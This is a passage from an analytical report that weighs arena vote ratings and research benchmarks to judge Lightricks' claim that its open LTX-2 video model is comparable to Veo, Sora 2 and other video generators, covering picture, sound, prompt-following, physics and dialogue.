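A problem with this comparison is that Arena appears to have stopped showing Wan2.2 to text-to-video voters before LTX-2 19B arrived. If so, hardly anyone on the site compared the two directly. LTX-2's vote total tripled between February and May, while Wan2.2's fell slightly, presumably because Arena removed some old votes. LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2025) already listed 11,430 votes for Wan2.2 on 12 December 2025, more than three weeks before Lightricks released the LTX-2 weights.

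The Bradley-Terry model can still rank Wan2.2 and LTX-2, because both met some of the same opponents. If each beat a third model 45% of the time, the two get the same rating. But this assumes that the voters and prompts stayed much the same, and they probably didn't. In December people voted through the chat service Discord. Arena later opened video voting on its website and told users to expect some movement in the scores as a broader audience brought new kinds of prompts and more languages. Wan2.2's votes therefore came from the Discord period, while many of LTX-2's probably came from the website. A gap of 20 points, or of 2, is therefore too small to mean much.

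The gap between LTX-2 and the closed models is much too large to dismiss in this way. In February, Veo 3 with sound and Sora 2 both scored 1340 on the text-to-video board, 230 points above LTX-2 19B. At that gap, LTX-2 would be expected to get about 21% of the votes against either model.

### Why the boards disagree

About 60% of viewers at Artificial Analysis would choose LTX-2 Pro over Wan2.2, while about 47% at Arena in February would choose LTX-2 19B over Wan2.2. The two sites' results differ much more for image-to-video, where LTX-2 Pro ranked third at Artificial Analysis in November and LTX-2 19B ranked 30th of 33 at Arena three months later. New competitors can explain some of that difference in rank, but not why LTX-2 beat Wan2.2 at one site and lost to it at the other.

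The results probably differ because the sites tested different products. Lightricks' hosted service does more than run the published weights, if Mordi is right, and LTX-2 Pro may also use a better version of the model. Ratings from a third voting site, Design Arena, fit this explanation. Magic Hour (2026), a video company that collects rankings from several arenas, listed the Design Arena ratings of LTX-2 19B and Wan2.2 as 1052 each in April. So the hosted LTX-2 beat Wan2.2 at the one site that tested it, while the downloadable model tied with Wan2.2 at two sites and lost to it on image-to-video at one of them.

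LTX-2's heavy compression should also damage the downloadable model's output most visibly in image-to-video, because viewers can compare the clip with the original photograph. Extra processing on Lightricks' servers might hide some of this damage. That would explain why the hosted version did so much better at animating still images, but nobody outside the company can check whether this happens.

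The ratings may also depend on the settings used. "LTX-2 19B" could be the full model or the distilled one, with one stage or two, and these differ in quality as well as speed. Both sites make some allowance for such differences. Artificial Analysis stops counting a model's old votes after a switch to a different hosting company, and it may label a distilled version as "Modified" and hide it from the default ranking. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a similar correction in August, when the site replaced an image model's scores from the hosting company fal.ai with scores from the developer's own service. If the host of LTX-2 19B used a fast, low-quality setting, the model's rating would understate the quality users can get from the weights at slower settings.

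Frame rate is a weaker explanation. Wan2.2's 16 frames per second should count against it everywhere, so it can't explain why Wan2.2 did relatively better at Arena unless the host there filled in the missing frames.

The two sites also use different prompts. Arena's users write their own, while Artificial Analysis supplies the prompts and by December 2026 was deliberately making them difficult, with several interacting subjects and large movements. It also has a language model expand the prompt if the developer recommends this. LTX-2 was trained on very detailed descriptions, so it could do better with expanded prompts than with one-line requests. This might account for a modest gap, and could easily be tested by sending both sites' prompts to the same version of LTX-2.

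Sound doesn't seem to explain the disagreement about Wan2.2. Artificial Analysis never pairs a clip that has sound with a silent one, but Arena ranks them together, and sound is normally a big advantage there. In February, Veo 3 scored 1340 with sound and 1256 without, which means 62% of viewers would choose the version with sound. For Veo 3 Fast, the figure was 64%. LTX-2 only tied with the silent Wan2.2 on Arena, though its sound should have given it an advantage if visitors heard it. If they didn't, the two models tied on picture alone.

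An arena could resolve most of this uncertainty by ranking LTX-2 Pro and the full downloadable model on the same leaderboard, using the same prompts and playing the clips with sound.

### How far "comparable" holds

There is a decent case for what Lightricks claimed. When the company wrote its report, the only large public vote that included LTX-2 placed it level with Veo 3, Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro. The voters didn't know which model they were watching, and 48% against 52% can fairly be called "comparable". Arena votes also don't reflect some of LTX-2's strengths. In its November announcement, Lightricks reasonably complained that the benchmark didn't take account of 20-second clips. Even under its newer rules, Artificial Analysis uses 10-second clips and shrinks anything larger than 1080p, so LTX-2 can't gain votes for longer clips or 4K.

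But the technical report's claim is about picture and sound together, and the public vote was on picture alone. For clips with sound, the only evidence at the time was the internal study, which later votes contradict by a wide margin. A model whose true win rate is 25% would almost never look tied, even in a study with only 100 votes. If Lightricks' participants did find the models about equal, then compared with Artificial Analysis's voters, they must have seen easier prompts, a better version of LTX-2 or different settings, or had different tastes.

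The June board is not an exact comparison, because it has Veo 3.1 in place of Veo 3 and a December version of Sora 2 that may have been better than the original. However, LTX-2 also trails earlier Sora and Veo models. Sora 2 Pro on that board dates from September 2025, before LTX-2 came out, and viewers would choose it over LTX-2 Pro about 72% of the time. Veo 3 itself was on Arena's February board, 230 points ahead of the downloadable model, LTX-2 19B. Even with its sound removed, Veo 3 led by 146 points, which gives LTX-2 19B an expected 30% of the votes between them.

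"Comparable" was about right for silent text-to-video clips from the hosted LTX-2 Pro in November 2025. It was wrong for clips with sound, at least with Artificial Analysis's prompts and voters, and nothing in the public votes supports it for the weights Lightricks released.

The claim that LTX-2 was the best open model for video with sound is better supported. In June 2026, Lightricks had the only open models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard for video with sound, so it led the open models by default. Wan2.2 could not compete on that leaderboard, and Alibaba had kept the weights of Wan 2.6 closed.

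### Open models in late 2026

LTX-2.5 has narrowed the gap with Google, at least when animating still images. On Artificial Analysis's October 2026 board for image-to-video with sound, LTX-2.5 Fast scored 984 and Veo 3.1 scored 1028. At those scores, about 44% of viewers would choose LTX-2.5 Fast over Veo 3.1, which is much closer to "comparable" than LTX-2 ever got with sound. But Veo 3.1 was by then only 13th on that board, and an open model from another company was first with 1140.

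That model is MiniMax H3, from the Chinese company MiniMax. In November 2026 it also led the open-weights board for text-to-video with sound:

| Open model, with sound | Rating | Price per minute |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 (768p) | 1159 ± 13 | $4.80 |
| Pika H3 Flex | 1124 ± 14 | $2.10 |
| LTX-2.5 Fast | 939 ± 14 | $7.80 |
| LTX-2.5 Pro | 938 ± 14 | $10.20 |
| LTX-2.3 Pro | 885 ± 15 | $4.80 |
| LTX-2.3 Fast | 836 ± 16 | $3.60 |

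LTX-2.5 is an improvement on LTX-2.3, and about 58% of viewers would choose LTX-2.5 Pro over its predecessor. But viewers would choose it over MiniMax H3 only about 22% of the time, slightly less often than they would have chosen LTX-2 Pro over Veo 3.1 in June. The result is almost the same for videos made from still images. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, MiniMax H3 scores 1133 and the two versions of LTX-2.5 score 912 and 911. The hosted version of MiniMax H3 also costs less than half as much as LTX-2.5 Pro.

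In Arena's image-to-video ranking on 1 December 2026, MiniMax H3 was third of 51 models, only 15 points behind the leader, Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. Wan2.2-A14B was 46th (Arena, 2026).

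## Quality measured by research benchmarks

Votes show which clip people prefer, but not why. Several research teams have built benchmarks that score aspects of quality separately, such as picture sharpness, sound clarity and how closely a clip matches the prompt. On the simplest measures of picture and sound, LTX-2 roughly matches or beats Sora 2. It does worse than both Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 at following the prompt.

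### Which models the researchers tested

*T2AV-Compass* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests 15 systems on 500 detailed prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, produced 400 of them by adding detail to shorter prompts from existing sources. The other 100 describe real YouTube clips. Automatic metrics score the technical quality of the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judges whether they follow the prompt and seem real.

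Two of the authors work on Kling, a competing video model from the Chinese company Kuaishou. Kling was tested at 1080p, while most systems ran at 720p, and some of the prompts came from Kling users. Kling finished third, and none of this gives Veo 3.1 or Sora 2 an obvious advantage over LTX-2. A bigger worry for this comparison is that a Google model judged Google's Veo. As a check, the team had people compare clips from five of the systems, and they also put Veo 3.1 first, but the five didn't include LTX-2 or Sora 2.

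*AVGen-Bench* (Zhou, Lai and colleagues, 2026) used 235 prompts for tasks such as advertisements, cooking tutorials and chemistry demonstrations, and scored the clips on ten dimensions. In OHBench, the benchmark from *OmniHuman* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), models animated still images of people. *Sci-VBench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compiled 1,253 science prompts written by people trained in each subject. To save money, it ran the closed models on only 150 of these prompts, and experts rated every clip from that smaller set.

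| Benchmark | LTX | Veo | Sora | Wan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2AV-Compass | LTX-2 | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2 | Wan2.2 plus a sound model |
| AVGen-Bench | LTX-2 and LTX-2.3, 10 s | Veo 3.1 Fast and Quality, 8 s | Sora 2, 12 s | Wan2.2 plus a sound model, 5 s |
| OHBench | LTX-2, about 5 s | Veo 3 or 3.1, about 5 s | Sora 2, about 5 s | Wan 2.5, about 5 s |
| Sci-VBench | LTX-2 19B distilled and LTX-2.3, 15 s | Veo 3.1 and 3.1 Fast, 8 s | Sora 2, 15 s | Wan2.2-5B, 15 s |

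None of these benchmarks covers exactly the four models in Lightricks' claims. Three of them include Veo 3.1 instead of Veo 3, and Zhu and colleagues call their version Veo 3.1 in the text but Veo 3 in the results. If Veo 3.1 is better than Veo 3, its lead over LTX-2 is larger than Veo 3's would be.

The Wan2.2 entries are also imperfect. Because Wan2.2 is silent, two of the teams added sound with a separate model. The settings in AVGen-Bench, five seconds at 16 frames per second, match the 14B model, while Cao and colleagues write only "Wan-2.2" without giving the model size. Zhang and colleagues used the 5B model, which is a poor guide to the larger model that Alibaba promoted for quality.

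### Picture, sound and timing

Cao and colleagues measured technical picture quality with DOVER++, a program that gives lower scores for noise, blur and compression flaws. A second program rated the beauty of individual frames. These are their main automatic scores, with sound for Wan2.2 from Hunyuan-Foley:

| T2AV-Compass, automatic scores | LTX-2 | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2 | Wan2.2 with sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
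| Technical picture quality | 7.16 | 13.39 | 7.57 | 13.43 |
| Picture aesthetics | 4.66 | 5.43 | 4.11 | 5.61 |
| Sound aesthetics | 6.74 | 6.82 | 5.58 | 6.35 |
| Speech quality | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.49 | – |
| Match between prompt and picture | 0.241 | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.246 |
| Synchronisation error (lower is better) | 0.876 | 0.678 | 0.810 | 0.794 |

LTX-2 and Sora 2 are close on technical picture quality, and both score little more than half as high as Veo 3.1 and Wan2.2. Zhou and colleagues used a different program and also found Veo 3.1 and Wan2.2 ahead. Veo 3.1 Quality scored 0.954 and Wan2.2 scored 0.936, compared with 0.848 for Sora 2 and 0.828 for LTX-2. Wan2.2's lead over LTX-2 is consistent with the votes, in which the downloadable LTX-2 did no better than Wan2.2 and sometimes worse. Heavy compression could explain LTX-2's low score, but the score alone doesn't prove it, because Sora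 2 scores about as low and OpenAI hasn't published how strongly it compresses video.

Automatic picture scores can also rank models in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues averaged six standard measures of video quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and LTX-2 scored 4.07 to Sora 2's 3.82. Experts who rated the picture quality of the same clips reversed the order, giving LTX-2 3.13 and Sora 2 3.40. Three of the six measures track how little the subject and background change and how smooth the motion is, so a clip in which little happens can score well on them.

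T2AV-Compass and AVGen-Bench both rate sound with Audiobox Aesthetics, a program that predicts how people would rate a recording. T2AV-Compass averages the program's scores for production quality and content usefulness, and on that average LTX-2 almost ties with Veo 3.1 and is well ahead of Sora 2. In AVGen-Bench, LTX-2 scored 6.84 for production quality alone, compared with 6.77 for Veo 3.1 Quality and 5.91 for Sora 2.

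These scores mostly measure how clean a recording is, so a crisp recording of the wrong sound can still score well. When Gemini rated how realistic the sound was, including whether objects sounded like the material they were made of, LTX-2 got 36 out of 100, Sora 2 got 46 and Veo 3.1 got 50. LTX-2's soundtracks therefore seem clean but unconvincing, which could explain why it did worse in the votes when viewers could hear the clips.

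Zhu and colleagues blame LTX-2's weaker sound on its small audio stream, the heavy compression of its audio latent and the quality of its training data. When they trained LTX-2 further on 200,000 of their own clips, its score for sound aesthetics rose from 3.69 to 4.13. Better data can evidently fix part of the problem, though the gain might be smaller on clips from other sources because the test clips came from the same collection as the training clips.

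The evidence on how well sound matches picture in timing is mixed. T2AV-Compass and AVGen-Bench both use Synchformer, a program that estimates the delay between seeing an event and hearing it. In T2AV-Compass, LTX-2 has the largest error of the three models with built-in sound. In AVGen-Bench, the average errors are practically tied, at 0.23 seconds for LTX-2, 0.24 for Veo 3.1 Quality and 0.25 for Sora 2. Because the prompts and clip lengths differed, it is safest to conclude that there is no clear ranking.

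The timing of lip movements is easier to rank. Zhou and colleagues measured an average error of 3.59 frames for Veo 3.1 Quality, 4.50 for Sora 2 and 4.76 for LTX-2. LTX-2.3 cut the error to 2.00, the lowest of the 12 systems they tested. However, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *CAST-Bench* that a small delay doesn't confirm that every sound comes from the right source. For example, a bark can start on time but come from the wrong dog.

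### Following the prompt

The older way to check whether a clip matches its prompt is to convert both into long lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. By this measure, all four systems in T2AV-Compass have about the same picture scores, between 0.241 and 0.246.

That near-tie probably means the measure is too crude. *AVBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested two programs of this type on pairs with small, deliberate mismatches, and both did no better than guessing. CLAP, which compares text with sound, was right 49% of the time, and ImageBind, used here to compare sound with video, was right 50% of the time.

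Cao and colleagues therefore also turned each prompt into a checklist. Gemini processed the clip at two frames per second, wrote out its reasoning and scored each item from 1 to 5. The team then converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 100. For realism, Gemini rated the clip's general quality without a checklist.

| T2AV-Compass, scores from Gemini | LTX-2 | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2 | Wan2.2 with sound |
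|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the prompt, picture | 64.0 | 76.2 | 74.9 | 64.5 |
| Following the prompt, sound | 64.7 | 67.9 | 72.9 | 37.1 |
| Video realism | 90.0 | 87.1 | 85.5 | 89.6 |
| Sound realism | 36.2 | 50.0 | 46.0 | 41.3 |
| Average | 63.7 | 70.3 | 69.8 | 58.1 |

LTX-2 has the highest average score of any open system, but it is 11 to 12 points behind Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 on how well the picture follows the prompt. The gap is widest for factual knowledge, such as what a particular landmark looks like, where LTX-2 scores 45, Veo 3.1 scores 75 and Sora 2 scores 80. LTX-2 also does worse when people or objects have to interact. It scores higher than both on camera movement, with 69 against 53 for Veo 3.1 and 44 for Sora 2.

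LTX-2 follows instructions about speech and music as well as Veo 3.1 does, but it scores 42 on sound effects, compared with 58 for Veo 3.1 and 64 for Sora 2. Sora 2 added unrequested speech more often than the other two, and the penalty for this lowered its sound score.

Wan2.2 scores lower than LTX-2 for sound almost entirely because it can't generate speech. The overall score averages speech, sound effects and music, and a system without speech gets zero for that part. On sound effects and music alone, LTX-2 averages 56, while Wan2.2 averages 56 or 57, depending on which of two models adds the sound.

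All the models do worse as prompts become more complicated. When a prompt contains at least four events, LTX-2 fails 80% of the time, compared with 63% for Wan 2.6. This is further evidence against Lightricks' claim that LTX-2 is especially suited to complex narratives, although none of these clips ran for the full 20 seconds that LTX-2 can generate.

The scores depend on how well Gemini judges video. On a sample of 50 prompts, its scores for following the prompt and for video realism differed from the average human score by about one point on the five-point scale. Two human raters typically differed from each other by slightly less. This comparison favors Gemini, because a rater's score is usually closer to an average than to another individual's score. For sound realism, Gemini's scores differed from the human average by 1.4 points, so the 10-point gap between LTX-2 and Sora 2 on that measure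 is less certain than the gap on following the prompt.

### Physical realism

LTX-2's best result in T2AV-Compass is for video realism, where it ranked first of 15 systems. This score measures whether motion is smooth, objects keep their shape, and nothing vanishes or changes for no reason. It is based on two frames per second, which is not many for judging smooth motion, so a small lead should be treated with some caution. A model may also make fewer visible mistakes if it generates simpler action, and LTX-2 scored lower than Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 on the movements and interactions that prompts asked for.

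Zhou and colleagues scored two kinds of physics separately. For basic motion, such as whether a falling object follows a believable path, LTX-2 and Sora 2 both scored 4.05 out of 5, ahead of Veo 3.1 Quality at 3.74. For cause and effect, LTX-2 scored 60 out of 100, Veo 3.1 Quality scored 69 and Sora 2 scored 79. In one cause-and-effect prompt, sodium falls into water and should float, but almost every model got this wrong, often by making it sink.

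The prompts in Sci-VBench go further in this direction. They describe only the start of a process, and the model has to work out what happens next. Experts rated the results from 1 to 5:

| Sci-VBench, expert ratings | LTX-2 | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2 | Wan2.2-5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture quality | 3.13 | 3.53 | 3.40 | 3.05 |
| Consistency over time | 2.74 | 2.66 | 2.29 | 2.82 |
| Following the prompt | 1.48 | 2.65 | 2.77 | 1.79 |
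| Scientific correctness | 1.12 | 2.37 | 2.24 | 1.21 |
| Average | 2.12 | 2.80 | 2.68 | 2.22 |

LTX-2's clips were more consistent over time than those of Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, but they averaged only 1.12 for scientific correctness. The lowest possible rating is 1, so at least 88% of the clips received it. Wan2.2-5B scored only slightly higher.

The test put LTX-2 at a disadvantage in two ways. The researchers used the distilled version, which may be worse than the full model, and they gave it short prompts, although Lightricks trained it on long, detailed descriptions. HaCohen and colleagues acknowledge that both factual accuracy and narrative coherence depend on outside help, such as a language model that writes the prompt.

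Zhang and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the prompts for two other open models in more concrete terms. The automatic score for scientific correctness rose by 23% for Wan2.2-5B and by 52% for HunyuanVideo-1.5, but HunyuanVideo-1.5 still reached only 2.20, compared with 2.72 for Sora 2 with the original prompts. LTX-2 would probably also improve with better prompts, but it would need a very large gain to catch up.

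### Why Sora 2 wins more votes

Sora 2 has a lower score than LTX-2 for clean sound and almost the same score for technical picture quality. Yet in the June votes on clips with sound, viewers would be expected to choose Sora 2 over LTX-2 Pro more than 70% of the time. AVGen-Bench offers a good explanation. Its total score gives 20% of the weight to picture and sound quality, 20% to timing, and 60% to seven more specific scores: lettering, faces, musical pitch, speech, the two kinds of physics, and the overall match with the prompt. The formula that Zhou and colleagues publish makes it possible to work out each part on a scale from 0 to 100:

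| AVGen-Bench | Picture and sound | Timing | Specific scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Quality | 81.6 | 53.6 | 65.4 | 66.3 |
| Sora 2 | 72.0 | 46.9 | 67.3 | 64.2 |
| LTX-2 | 75.6 | 47.3 | 53.4 | 56.6 |
| Wan2.2 with sound | 79.8 | 43.4 | 47.8 | 53.3 |

LTX-2 is slightly ahead of Sora 2 on the first two parts and 14 points behind on the third. More than half of the gap in their total scores comes from lettering, where LTX-2 scores 25 and Sora 2 scores 75. Someone who never needs readable signs or titles can ignore that part of the gap. LTX-2.3 has also raised the lettering score to 54. But Sora 2 leads by 22 points on how well the video matches the prompt overall, a difference every viewer is likely to notice.

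The more specific scores are fairly trustworthy. Ten expert raters assessed clips for 85 of the tasks, and their judgments correlated strongly (0.83 or higher) with the automatic scores on every dimension except musical pitch. No system could play the requested notes, so pitch hardly distinguishes the systems anyway.

Yang and colleagues found the same pattern for Sora 2 in AVBench, which covers five closed models but not LTX-2. Sora 2 came last for technical picture quality and audio quality, but first for how well the sound matched the video and how human its voices sounded. Viewers may enjoy a rough picture with a believable voice more than a polished clip in which something is wrong.

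The votes on videos with sound were also cast on output from the hosted LTX-2 Pro, while Zhou and colleagues tested the downloadable model, so Pro's weaknesses may be somewhat milder than these benchmarks suggest.

### People, speakers and languages

LTX-2 does comparatively well at animating people. OHBench, by Zhu and colleagues, describes it as the strongest open model overall, though closed models lead on most measures. Veo does better than LTX-2 on 10 of the 11 measures that deal specifically with people, such as steady faces, natural interaction and clear speech. LTX-2 does better than Sora 2 on five of the 11 and worse on six. It is better at conversation between two people, while Sora 2 is better at lip movements and at making hands touch objects naturally.

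LTX-2 has the highest score of all the models for listener realism, 8.94 out of 10, compared with 8.84 for Veo and 7.91 for Sora 2. For this measure, Gemini 3 judges whether the right person is speaking and whether the other person's mouth stays still. The result is surprising because LTX-2 sometimes gives a line to the wrong character, as its developers admit. It may have scored well because the clips were only about five seconds long and had at most two people, which made such mistakes less likely.

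Longer conversations give a very different result. For *MTAVG-Bench* (2026), 20 people watched clips of dialogue with several speakers and decided whether each clip succeeded in various ways. They saw LTX-2.3, not the original LTX-2:

| Clips that people judged successful | LTX-2.3 | Sora 2 | Veo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right character speaks | 24% | 75% | 61% |
| Characters take turns properly | 19% | 64% | 72% |
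| Lips match the speech | 58% | 79% | 73% |
| Good picture quality | 74% | 85% | 92% |
| Average of nine criteria | 43% | 73% | 67% |

LTX-2.3 is much closer to its rivals on picture quality than on conversation. It trails Sora 2 by 51 points on choosing the right speaker, a fault Lightricks had already admitted in LTX-2. It is unclear how many LTX-2.3 clips were tested, because the stated total of 3,000, at 1,000 per model, covers only three of the five models in the results. Still, the gap is too large to be ordinary sampling error.

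CAST-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, seems to contradict this. On single-shot prompts, it scored LTX-2.3 at 7.86 for matching lines to speakers, LTX-2.5 at 7.56 and Veo 3.1 at 6.80. But it compares the script with a transcript that labels each speaker, which can show that two voices said the right lines but may not reveal that the wrong character's lips were moving. People who watch the clip would notice, so the human judgments in MTAVG-Bench are better evidence on this point.

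CAST-Bench also scores the newer LTX models close to Veo 3.1 overall, with 73.6 for both LTX-2.3 and LTX-2.5 and 74.5 for Veo 3.1. But viewers have clearly preferred both Veo 3.1 and LTX-2.5 to LTX-2.3, so an overall score combining many small measurements can miss differences that people notice immediately.

There is much less evidence about how the models perform in different languages. HaCohen and colleagues warn that LTX-2 may pronounce words less accurately or match sound and picture less well in languages and dialects with little training data. CAST-Bench has 100 speech prompts in nine languages, but 79 are in English or Chinese, which leaves an average of three for each of the other seven.
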